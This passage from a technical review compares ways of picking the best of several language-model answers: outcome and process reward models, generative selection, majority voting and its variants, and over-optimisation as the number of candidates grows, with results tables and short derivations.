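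The wider comparison used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects, mostly with ten answer options. The 84,098 training solutions were adapted from an earlier project called VersaPRM. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written them, and a larger Llama model had labelled their steps. Most subjects had between 400 and 500 training questions, but philosophy had 199, computer science 110 and history 81.

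The main reward models had 14 billion parameters and selected from 16 candidates for each of 2,063 test questions. The candidates came from five generators. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The discriminative PRM uses the minimum rule.

| Generator | One answer | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative PRM | Generative ORM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
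| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 90.2 |

The generative ORM came first with every generator. It recovered between 42% and 59% of the headroom, while the discriminative ORM recovered between 26% and 48%. Its lead over the next-best reward model ranged from 2.0 to 5.0 points. By Wang's rule the standard error of such a difference is about one point, so even the smallest lead is about two standard errors. (The five leads are not independent, since they share the same questions and reward models.)

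The two discriminative models were never more than 0.8 points apart, and with the strongest generator neither did much better than voting. Step scoring therefore lost the advantage it had in maths, but judging the whole solution was not enough by itself to gain one.

Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is fair compared with the generative ORM but too harsh compared with the two discriminative models. With 16 candidates, the generative PRM stayed within two points of both discriminative models, and it beat both on candidates from two of the five generators.

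The same overall pattern held on three specialised tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exams) and LEXam (law exams). It also held on MMLU-Pro with a smaller base model of 8 billion parameters.

### From a written check to a score

One of the law questions in the training data is whether a shopper who sees a display case about to fall on a stranger and does nothing had a legal duty to help. The candidate solution is that the shopper had no duty, because the two have no special relationship. The written check confirms that Good Samaritan laws protect people who help and do not oblige anyone to do so. It then resolves a doubt, that some jurisdictions might impose a duty when helping is safe, on the grounds that the common law traditionally does not. A discriminative model would have to do all of this internally before outputting a score.

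The generative ORM's score is the average probability of "Yes" over several such checks. If three checks end with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the candidate scores 0.65 and loses to one whose checks all end at 0.80. Averaging limits the effect of a single faulty check and produces graded scores that rarely tie.

For the 14 subjects, Lee and colleagues used ten checks per candidate. Scoring took about 0.057 seconds per candidate, compared with 0.0005 seconds for a discriminative model. Scoring 16 candidates therefore takes about 0.9 seconds instead of less than 0.01. The delay is tolerable in many uses, but scoring takes more than a hundred times as much computation, some of which could have been used to generate more candidates.

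Having a reward model write out its evaluation also reduces the training data it needs. When Lee and colleagues trained and tested each reward model on a single subject, both discriminative models lost a lot of accuracy compared with training on all 14 subjects. The generative models lost little accuracy, and in some subjects they improved.

It is unclear how much of the generative ORM's lead comes from judging the whole solution. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than twice the ORM's size, wrote its training checks, so the ORM learned from a stronger model's reasoning as well as from the labels. The discriminative models learned only from the labels, so comparing the discriminative ORM and PRM is the cleanest test of whole-solution judging against step scoring, and they tied. The generative PRM had the same teacher and the same number of checks as the generative ORM, and it trailed by 2.2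 to 5.6 points. But its training set was only about half as large, and the reasons for that partly explain its weaker results.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

A PRM usually learns from labels that stop at the first mistake, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too. That assumption doesn't hold for newer reasoning models, which often go back, correct an error and reach the right answer.

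Lee and colleagues tested reward models on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. There are about 520 of these, or 15.3% of the benchmark. Both PRMs were particularly bad at recognising that the answers were right. Increasing the base model from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters made the ORMs better on these solutions and the PRMs worse. A larger PRM may simply follow the rule in its training data more closely.

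An ORM could also do well here by remembering the answers to well-known problems and ignoring the reasoning. Lee and colleagues checked for this by replacing every step except the last with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' performance fell sharply, especially for the larger ones, so they were using the reasoning.

The test still favours lenient judges. Every solution in it has a correct answer, so a model that approved everything would get a perfect score. In some of these solutions, a mistake is never fixed and the answer is correct only by luck, so a PRM is right to reject the reasoning.

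### Errors that grow with length

Suppose a PRM accepts each correct step with probability 0.98, and its mistakes are independent. It then accepts every step of a flawless $T$-step solution with probability $0.98^T$, which is 0.82 for ten steps and 0.55 for thirty. If one rejected step is enough to reject a solution, the PRM would reject almost half of all flawless thirty-step solutions.

This need not ruin selection, because long wrong solutions also have more chances to be rejected. Suppose a wrong solution contains one bad step, which the PRM misses 20% of the time. The solution passes with probability 0.17 at ten steps and 0.11 at thirty. With two candidates of equal length and a simple pass or fail for each, headroom recovered is the pass rate of correct solutions minus that of wrong ones, which falls from 65% at ten steps to 43% at thirty. The PRM still helps at thirty steps, but less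 than at ten, even though its accuracy on each step is the same.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $\Delta$ be the logarithm of the PRM's score minus the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is correct. Then

$$\mathbb E[\Delta^2]\ \ge\ (\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T$$

so the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For example, if each step adds an independent error of 0.1 to the log score, the typical error is 0.32 after ten steps and 0.55 after thirty. The score is then typically off by a factor of 1.4 or 1.7. For a generative PRM, the randomness of the written checks adds a further term $\tau^2$ inside the brackets.

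The proof relies on several assumptions:

- If the last step is correct, all earlier steps are correct, so the true probability is a product of step probabilities.
- The PRM multiplies its step scores.
- The random error in the log score has a variance of at least $\sigma^2$ per step on average. Some steps can be error-free if others make up for them.
- Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated. Nearby errors can partly cancel, but their covariance is never below $-\rho$, and $\sigma^2$ is larger than $2k\rho$.
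- The variance of an ORM's random error has a limit that does not depend on length.

The first assumption excludes solutions that recover from a mistake, which the paper's other main argument about long solutions is about. The second assumption doesn't match the experiments, which used the minimum, but the choice of rule made little difference in those experiments.

The last assumption, that the random part of an ORM's error does not grow with solution length, is more serious. An ORM also has to read the longer solution, so its error could grow too. The contrast between the two types therefore follows largely from the assumption, and measurements are needed to show whether ORMs really hold up better.

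The measurements partly support this. When Lee and colleagues grouped solutions by number of steps, both PRMs became much worse than the ORMs at judging the outcome of long solutions. To examine selection, they correlated each subject's average solution length with the reward model's gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.32 for the discriminative ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With only 14 subjects, a correlation must be above about 0.53 or below about −0.53 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the generative PRM's is significant. The discriminative PRM's gains had practically no relation to length, although the theorem also applies to it.

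### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

Outside maths, step labels usually come from a language model. The Llama model that labelled the MMLU-Pro solutions was given the correct answer and asked to identify the first bad step. Its instructions defined a bad step as one that was wrong or off-topic, led to a dead end, or took too much effort to verify. A PRM trained on these labels learns a mixture of correctness and clarity, plus whatever mistakes the labelling model made.

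To measure the effect of labeling mistakes, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step's label. On GSM8K solutions, the discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to this noise, while the generative PRM was robust to it. Random flips only roughly approximate a language model's mistakes, which tend to repeat on the same kinds of step.

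The generative PRM has a different problem. QwQ-32B wrote four checks for every training solution, and Lee and colleagues discarded those that disagreed with the labels (*consensus filtering*). An ORM check has to match only one label, but a PRM check has to match every label up to the first mistake. If a check matches each step's label with probability 0.95, it survives 60% of the time for a correct ten-step solution and 21% of the time for a correct thirty-step one. Filtering therefore removes long solutions from the training set disproportionately.

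The appendix gives the effect for each subject. The length gap is the Wasserstein distance between the lengths of the training and test solutions. This is roughly the average number of steps by which the lengths in one set would have to change to match those in the other. The overall gap was 0.2 before filtering.

| Subject | Checks kept, ORM | Checks kept, PRM | Length gap, ORM | Length gap, PRM |
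|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 37.0% | 13.5% | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| Chemistry | 71.9% | 30.1% | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Physics | 77.0% | 34.2% | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Maths | 70.3% | 30.8% | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Business | 54.3% | 24.7% | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Computer science | 70.1% | 38.9% | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Biology | 42.0% | 30.4% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Economics | 50.9% | 37.0% | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Law | 51.6% | 22.7% | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Philosophy | 48.6% | 26.8% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
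| Health | 40.5% | 27.7% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Other | 42.9% | 31.0% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Psychology | 28.3% | 22.8% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| History | 28.4% | 26.0% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **All** | **51.1%** | **28.0%** | **0.5** | **3.1** |

The damage is worst in maths and other subjects that involve calculation, and mild in law and history. But on PRM800K, which has human labels, the same kind of filtering brought the lengths closer to those of the test set.

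The generative PRM tended to gain less over voting in subjects with larger gaps (a correlation of −0.63). Its gain had almost the same correlation with solution length, and the two explanations are hard to separate because filtering does the most harm where solutions are long.

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair the data, which is a better test. One repair relaxed the filter to keep any check whose step verdicts were consistent with the final outcome. This raised the share of checks kept from 28% to 46% and cut the length gap from 3.1 to 2.0. With Llama-3.1-8B's candidates, the generative PRM's accuracy rose by 0.6 points, closing about a tenth of its gap to the generative ORM. Another repair replaced about 60% of the step labels with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash. This raised the discriminative PRM's accuracy by 1.0 points and the generative PRM's by 0.6.

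These are small gains for large changes to the data. Either the repaired data still had most of the original faults, or label noise and filtering account for only a small part of the generative PRM's weakness. In the second case, the main handicap may be having to give a verdict on every step.

### Choosing between candidates side by side

A generative ORM judges each candidate separately, while *generative selection* puts all the candidates into one prompt and asks a reasoning model to pick the best. The model can then look at the step where two solutions disagree. GenSelect, an earlier method, did this by prompting alone and worked well mainly with large models.

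Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, used reinforcement learning to teach the task to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3-1.7B. For maths, training worked as follows:

1. They picked 37,000 problems that Qwen3-1.7B solves less than half the time.
2. They put between 2 and 16 of its own solutions into each prompt, with at least one correct and no more than half correct.
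3. The model compared the solutions in writing and ended with the number of its choice.
4. It earned a reward if that solution was correct, and training made rewarded responses more likely.

They trained a separate selector on programming problems in the same way, using unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output) to decide which solutions were correct. The candidates are fixed in advance, so each needs checking only once, whereas if a model merged them into a new answer, that answer would need its own check.

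The table shows accuracy in percent with eight candidates from Qwen3-1.7B. The maths column averages results from three school and student contests with 30 problems each, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Selector | Maths contests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 36.1 | 33.5 |
| Majority voting | 47.0 | Not applicable |
| 1.7B, prompted only | 37.9 | 34.7 |
| 1.7B, trained on code | 42.6 | 36.8 |
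| 1.7B, trained on maths | 51.8 | 36.5 |
| 8B, prompted only | 53.3 | 41.2 |
| Oracle | 61.1 | 45.6 |

Without training, the small model selected solutions barely better than chance. Training on maths brought it almost to the level of a model nearly five times its size. The skill transferred better from maths to code than from code to maths. On LiveCodeBench, maths training produced about four-fifths of the gain from code training, while on the maths contests, code training produced only a third of the gain from maths training.

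Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that code is harder to learn from because unit tests are unreliable. A faulty program can pass a short list of tests, and a good one can fail because of formatting. Judging a program also means considering unusual inputs and running time, as well as whether the method is right.

The maths selector's 4.8-point lead over voting is less certain than its gain from training. The contests have only 90 problems, which gives a standard error of about five points by Wang's rule. Most of the lead also comes from one contest. With candidates from stronger generators, the lead was 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.3 points for Qwen3-8B. With each of the three generators, the code-trained selector did worse than voting on the contests.

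Voting is hard to apply to programs, so it is fairer to compare selection with a single answer. By that comparison, the benefit shrank as the generator improved. Both trained selectors added less than one point to the 55.8% accuracy of Qwen3-8B's programs, out of a possible 11 points.

Toshniwal and colleagues did not test their selectors against a trained ORM or PRM, so it remains open whether comparing candidates beats scoring them one at a time. Comparison is also limited in practice because all the candidates must fit into one prompt. The selectors' training data excluded prompts longer than 16,000 tokens, and a single solution from a current reasoning model can exceed that.

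### The reply from the step-scoring side

Lee and colleagues themselves recommend a discriminative PRM when solutions are short, step labels are clean and answers are needed quickly. They recommend the generative ORM for long solutions and mixed subjects, if enough compute is available. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which conditions are typical.

Their training methods also leave room for doubt. They trained adapters, small sets of added parameters, while keeping the base model fixed. They expect full training to show the same pattern but did not test this. The adapter settings alone are unlikely to explain the results, because doubling the size of the discriminative PRM's adapter added 0.5 points, while the generative ORM led that PRM by more than four.

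A bigger gap is that all the training was supervised. The generative PRM had to imitate filtered checks, and the filtering removed the long solutions. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such checks. TIPS, described in the previous section, trains a model to write step verdicts but rewards only the final verdict, so it needs neither step labels nor consensus filtering. Nobody has yet tested a PRM trained this way in the 14-subject comparison.

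Step scorers may also do better outside maths with a different training target. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ContextPRM* that PRMs generalise poorly because they learn to verify facts specific to one subject. They train theirs to judge whether each step follows coherently from its context, and report consistent gains in subjects where earlier PRMs had struggled. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that PRMs trained on maths did about as well on code as those trained for programming.

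In maths, where the labels are better, written checks have made PRMs much stronger. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to analyse each step in words, write and run a short program to test it, and then give a verdict. On ProcessBench, a 7-billion-parameter version scored 80.5% when it averaged eight checks, compared with 60.0% for a model trained on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" directly. Most of the gain came from the written analysis, since a version trained without programs reached 78.8%.

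*GenPRM* also improved the rollout labels. A fixed rule treats a step as correct if any completion after it succeeds, even if the step made success much less likely. *GenPRM* instead divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it, and accepts the step if the ratio is at least 0.8. A step that lowers the rate from 10% to 9% on a hard problem therefore passes, while one that lowers it from 80% to 10% on an easier problem fails, even though some completions still succeed. This change raised the ProcessBench score from 73.2% to 75.2% with a single check. Filtering then discarded about half of the solutions, but the model trained on the remaining 23,000 still beat PRMs trained on more than ten times as many.

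Lee and colleagues left program-based checking out of their comparison because it doesn't extend directly to law or medicine. *GenPRM* was tested for selection only in maths and only against other PRMs and voting, so its results don't show that step verdicts beat a written verdict on the whole solution. It selected better than those PRMs on two maths contests, but its written checks use many tokens. On one of the contests, when the total number of tokens was small, using them to generate more candidates and take a majority vote was more accurate than using them on written checks.

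## The case for letting the candidates vote

Supporters of voting argue that agreement among candidates is good evidence of correctness. A vote needs no labels, training or second model, only a program that can match and count final answers. A reward model takes resources to train and run, so the fair test is whether it beats the vote, not just a randomly chosen candidate. Many reward models fail this test, including all nine process reward models from other projects that Zhang and colleagues compared with their own.

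Agreement is informative because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. The right answer can therefore win with far fewer than half the votes. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to each problem in MATH500. The right answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, but it had more than half the votes on only 20%.

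Wang and colleagues introduced voting in 2022. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, published the same year, reported that voting accuracy levelled off quickly as the number of candidates grew, while oracle accuracy kept rising.

### What each method converges to

With enough candidates, voting returns whichever answer the generator gives most often, as *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how fast this happens. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the probabilities of the two most common answers, and $A$ the number of possible answers. The vote returns the most common answer with probability at least

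$$1-(A-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

If there are five possible answers and the model gives the most likely one a probability 0.2 higher than the next, a vote among 200 candidates has at least a 93% chance of picking the most likely answer. If the gap is 0.05, the same guarantee requires 3,200 candidates. In practice, votes usually need fewer candidates than this because the bound is loose.

With enough candidates, voting is therefore either always right or always wrong on any one question, so its accuracy over a whole test levels off at the share of questions on which the generator's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured this in published logs, with 10,000 candidates per question on GSM8K and 256 on MATH500. The last column is calculated from their rounded figures.

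| Generator and test | One answer | Voting | Oracle | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% | 43% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% |

On MATH500, voting had almost reached its limit by 64 candidates.

Best-of-N converges to whatever the reward model scores highest, and Rakhsha and colleagues work out how often that is the right answer. If only right candidates can reach the very highest scores, the limit is 1, and if only wrong ones can, it is 0. In between, let $p$ be the generator's chance of giving the right answer. Let $c$ be how many times likelier a right candidate is than a wrong one to score above a threshold, as the threshold rises towards the maximum. The chance that best-of-N succeeds then tends to

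$$\frac{c\,p}{1-p+c\,p}$$

Bay and Yearick give the example of a true-or-false question. Right candidates score one point more than wrong ones, and each score also includes random noise from an exponential distribution. If the noise averages one point, $c$ is about 2.72. When the generator is right 30% of the time, best-of-N is right 54% of the time and voting always fails. When the generator is right 60% of the time, best-of-N reaches 80% and voting always succeeds. Bay and Yearick expect real reward models to fall somewhere between voting and the oracle, but the second case shows that a useful reward model can do worse than voting.

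### Sixteen candidates, three selectors

Suppose a generator produces 16 candidates for one question. Five give the right answer, seven share one wrong answer, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. Majority voting returns the shared wrong answer.

A reward model might give the five right candidates an average score of 0.8 and the seven that share the wrong answer an average of 0.5. Weighted voting then gives the right answer a total of 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 and the common wrong answer 7 × 0.5 = 3.5, so it chooses correctly. For the right answer to win, its candidates' average score must be more than 1.4 times the other group's. If their average were 0.65, they would total only 3.25 and lose, even though the reward model still scores them higher on average.

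Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, whatever the averages are. If one of the four stray candidates scores 0.95 and no right candidate scores above 0.9, best-of-N returns the stray answer. Weighted voting still picks the right answer, because the stray candidate adds only 0.95 to its answer's total. But if every score were 1 higher, the right answer would total 9.0 and the common wrong answer 10.5, so weighted voting would pick the wrong one.

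### A reward model learned from demonstrations

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared all three selectors at several values of N. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward from examples of good behaviour, which here are worked solutions by people or strong language models. The reward model learns to tell good solutions from bad ones:

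- Good solutions are the expert ones, plus any from the generator that reach the expert's final answer.
- Bad solutions are those from the generator that reach a different answer, plus expert solutions with deliberate errors added.

The method needs no separate answer checker, although the expert's final answer does much the same job as an answer key.

The reward model had three versions, trained on scores at the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. The candidates came from three generators fine-tuned on the expert solutions. The table shows the gain in percentage points over a random candidate, averaged across the nine combinations of generator and reward model version.

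| N | GSM8K, voting | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, weighted | MMLU-Pro, voting | MMLU-Pro, best-of-N | MMLU-Pro, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 8.1 |

At N = 2, voting can't help because the candidates either agree or tie, so the whole gain comes from the reward model. Voting had overtaken best-of-N by N = 5 on MMLU-Pro and by N = 8 on GSM8K. Weighted voting did best from N = 3 onwards, but at N = 16 its lead over plain voting was only 1.1 points on GSM8K and 0.5 on MMLU-Pro. By Wang's rule, the standard error of a single comparison on GSM8K is about one point. The reward model clearly helped with two or three candidates but added little to voting with 16.

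The study's headline gain of 17.4 points is measured against picking a candidate at random. Selection raised GSM8K accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7% for a generator whose training with the learned reward had gone badly. The same base model, only fine-tuned on the expert solutions, scored 70.1% with a single answer.

Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained on one dataset could select answers on another. Each reward model chose among 16 candidates from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. All 18 combinations beat a random candidate, a result they call uniformly positive transfer. The table's last row adds the gain from voting on the same generator's candidates. MedReason is a set of medical exam questions.

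| Reward model | Trained on | GSM8K gain | MMLU-Pro gain | MedReason gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 12.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 4.4 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedReason | 12.1 | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 13.0 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 8.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MedReason | 13.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None (voting) | | 15.6 | 7.5 | Not reported |

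Only one of the twelve reward-model gains on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro is larger than the gain from voting. The figures for models trained on MedReason also match those for models trained on the test's own dataset to the decimal in all four possible cases, which is more likely a copying error than a coincidence. The table therefore shows that these reward models carry some information to new tasks, but not that they are worth using there.

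### Majority of the Bests

Best-of-N can have a good chance of success and still be unreliable. Rakhsha and colleagues estimated the success rate of best-of-64 on 500 MMLU-Pro maths problems, and on about 175 of them it was between 10% and 90%. On those problems, a fresh set of 64 candidates could easily change the result. Their method, Majority of the Bests, looks for the answer that best-of-N would return most often:

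1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Pick m of them at random, with replacement, and record the answer of the highest-scored one.
3. Repeat this many times and return the answer that wins most often.

Nobody has to run the repetitions. The candidate ranked k-th from the bottom wins a resample with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m$$

In the earlier example of 16 candidates, the stray answer ranks first, followed by the five right candidates, the seven that share a wrong answer, and the other three strays. With m = 4, the top stray wins 23% of resamples, the right answer 62% and the common wrong answer 15%. The method therefore returns the right answer, although plain voting and best-of-N both fail. It uses only the order of the scores, so adding 1 to all of them does not change the result.

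The value of m has to be well below N, or the original winner dominates the resamples. Setting m to the square root of N works about as well as a more complex rule that picks the m at which the estimated winning probabilities are most stable.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the method with 128 candidates per question, three generators of 3 to 9 billion parameters and two outcome reward models, ArmoRM and GRM. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six pairings of generator and reward model, with m set by the more elaborate rule.

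| Test | Voting | Best-of-N | Weighted voting | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.8% | 63.2% |
| MMLU-Pro maths | 59.5% | 62.4% | 61.0% | 66.0% |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 48.7% | 50.9% | 52.8% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 83.0% | 84.4% | 81.5% | 85.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.1% | 79.2% | 62.4% | 79.2% |

These results are less favourable to plain voting than the previous study's. Best-of-N beat plain voting in 20 of the 30 setups, and Majority of the Bests beat it in all 30. Majority of the Bests also beat best-of-N in 23 setups, tied with it in two and lost to it in five. All five losses were on the two easiest tests.

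Weighted voting's accuracy dropped to between 36% and 55% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but only with the reward model GRM. The likely cause is negative scores, which make weighted voting favour rare answers. With a third reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, weighted voting recovered and beat Majority of the Bests in five of 15 setups.

Majority of the Bests has the same weakness as any vote. If the answer that best-of-N returns most often is wrong, the method selects it, whereas best-of-N would sometimes select a correct one by chance. Small resamples also make the method worse when correct candidates are rare and the reward model is accurate, because many resamples then contain no correct candidate.

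### Confidence and current reasoning models

Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which changes how their mistakes are distributed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same parameters. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to a problem more likely to match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH500, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Agreement between candidates is weaker evidence of correctness when wrong answers match more often.

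Reasoning also made mistakes rarer, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight candidates were right from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH500, going from one candidate to an eight-way vote removed about a quarter of the errors, both with and without reasoning.

An alternative to a reward model that takes little compute is to weight each vote by the generator's own confidence, such as the probability of its answer tokens. Althoubi tried seven such methods on eight models and five benchmarks. After Holm's correction, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted choice was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting changed too few answers to give a large benefit, but the tests could easily have missed a small one.

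Whether weighting votes by confidence helps also depends on how the generator was trained. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), switching from plain to confidence-weighted voting changed average accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 and −0.8 points for three training methods. Where accuracy fell, the model's stated confidence took only a few distinct values, so the weights hardly distinguished between candidates.

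*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found no consistent advantage over voting for a learned scorer. The scorer was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations. With 32 candidates from Qwen3-14B, choosing the candidate with the highest probe score gave 77.8% accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, compared with 77.1% for voting and 87.9% for the oracle. On NQ-open, which uses real search queries, accuracy was 45.8% with the probe and 49.2% with voting.

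These tests used lightweight scorers, and larger trained models have done better. Lee and colleagues' generative ORM beat voting by 4 to 17 points across 14 subjects, although none of the five generators tested was a dedicated reasoning model of the current kind. Toshniwal and colleagues' maths-trained selector beat voting by 2 to 5 points with Qwen3 generators, but on only 90 contest problems. A strong reward model can probably still improve on what voting achieves with reasoning models, but the evidence is thin.

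### What voting cannot reach

The main objection to voting is that it can never return a correct minority answer, however clear the reasoning behind it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured how often such an answer exists. The study gave 150 competition maths questions to three open reasoning models and took 16 responses per question. Voting was right 78.4% of the time, and an oracle that picks a correct response whenever there is one was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was among the responses in 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%). A perfect reward model could therefore add 9.3 points, but no selector could succeed in the other 12.3% of cases because none of the responses was correct.

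New evidence can correct some wrong votes. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve the question, and overrode the vote when at least six programs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. Asking the same model for eight more ordinary solutions hardly ever changed the result, as expected if they repeat the same mistakes.

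Varying the prompts can also turn up rare answers, but it can hurt voting. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that more variety helps an oracle whenever it makes a correct answer more likely to appear, but helps voting only if the correct answer becomes the most common one.

Matching the candidates' final answers can also be difficult, even in maths. Bay and Yearick could not report voting accuracy for one set of MATH logs because their program extracted numbers and could not read answers written as formulas. Althoubi counted 20 distinct answers from one model on a four-option test before he removed the responses that matched none of the options.

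Counting matching answers doesn't work for open-ended writing or for most code, although counting matching outputs sometimes works for programs if someone supplies inputs to run them on.

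## Whether drawing more candidates eventually hurts

As N grows, a vote settles on the generator's most common answer. Best-of-N doesn't settle this way, because each extra candidate could be a good answer or a bad one that the reward model overrates. *Over-optimisation* occurs when true quality falls while the winning score keeps rising.

Researchers agree that drawing more candidates can eventually hurt, but disagree about whether best-of-N is therefore flawed and needs replacing, or is sound with a sensible choice of N.

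### The early observations

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* reported in 2021 that accuracy on grade-school maths rose with the number of candidates up to a few hundred and then began to fall. It fell because a large enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. People could not judge enough answers, so a large reward model played the part of the human judge, and smaller reward models learned from its verdicts. For best-of-N with a small model, the gain in true score followed the curve

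$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers away from the generator's usual ones. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back.

For best-of-N, the divergence is at most

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

a bound that Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, credit to earlier work by Beirami and colleagues. To see where it comes from, rank all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of N lands at position $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which works out to the expression above. Repeated or tied answers make the true divergence smaller.

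The last column below uses invented constants, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$.

| N | Divergence | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.81 |

The peak is near N = 147, but the curve around it is very flat because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 loses 5% of the gain and takes ten times the computation. With constants like these, the extra computation is a better reason to stop than the loss of quality. A worse reward model would have a lower $\alpha$ or a higher $\beta$, and its peak would come earlier.

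### Coverage against reward error

Huang and colleagues (2025) derived an upper bound on the *regret* of best-of-N, which is the gap in average true reward between a good comparison policy $\pi^\star$ and the selector. For a given question, the bound depends on two quantities.

*Coverage* measures how hard it is for the generator to produce what the comparison policy would:

$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

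Suppose the generator is correct with probability $p$, and the comparison policy gives only the generator's correct answers, in the same proportions. Then $C=1/p$, so a generator that is correct one time in ten has $C=10$. A larger $C$ means worse coverage.

The *reward error* $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square difference between the learned and true rewards over the generator's answers. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the regret is at most a constant times

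$$R_{\max}\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$$

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer as good as the comparison policy's. The second term is the price of trusting the reward model, and it comes from a short argument:

1. Best-of-N returns any given answer at most N times as often as the generator produces it.
2. The average error on the winners is therefore the average error on ordinary answers, reweighted by factors no larger than N.
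3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this reweighted error is at most $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$.

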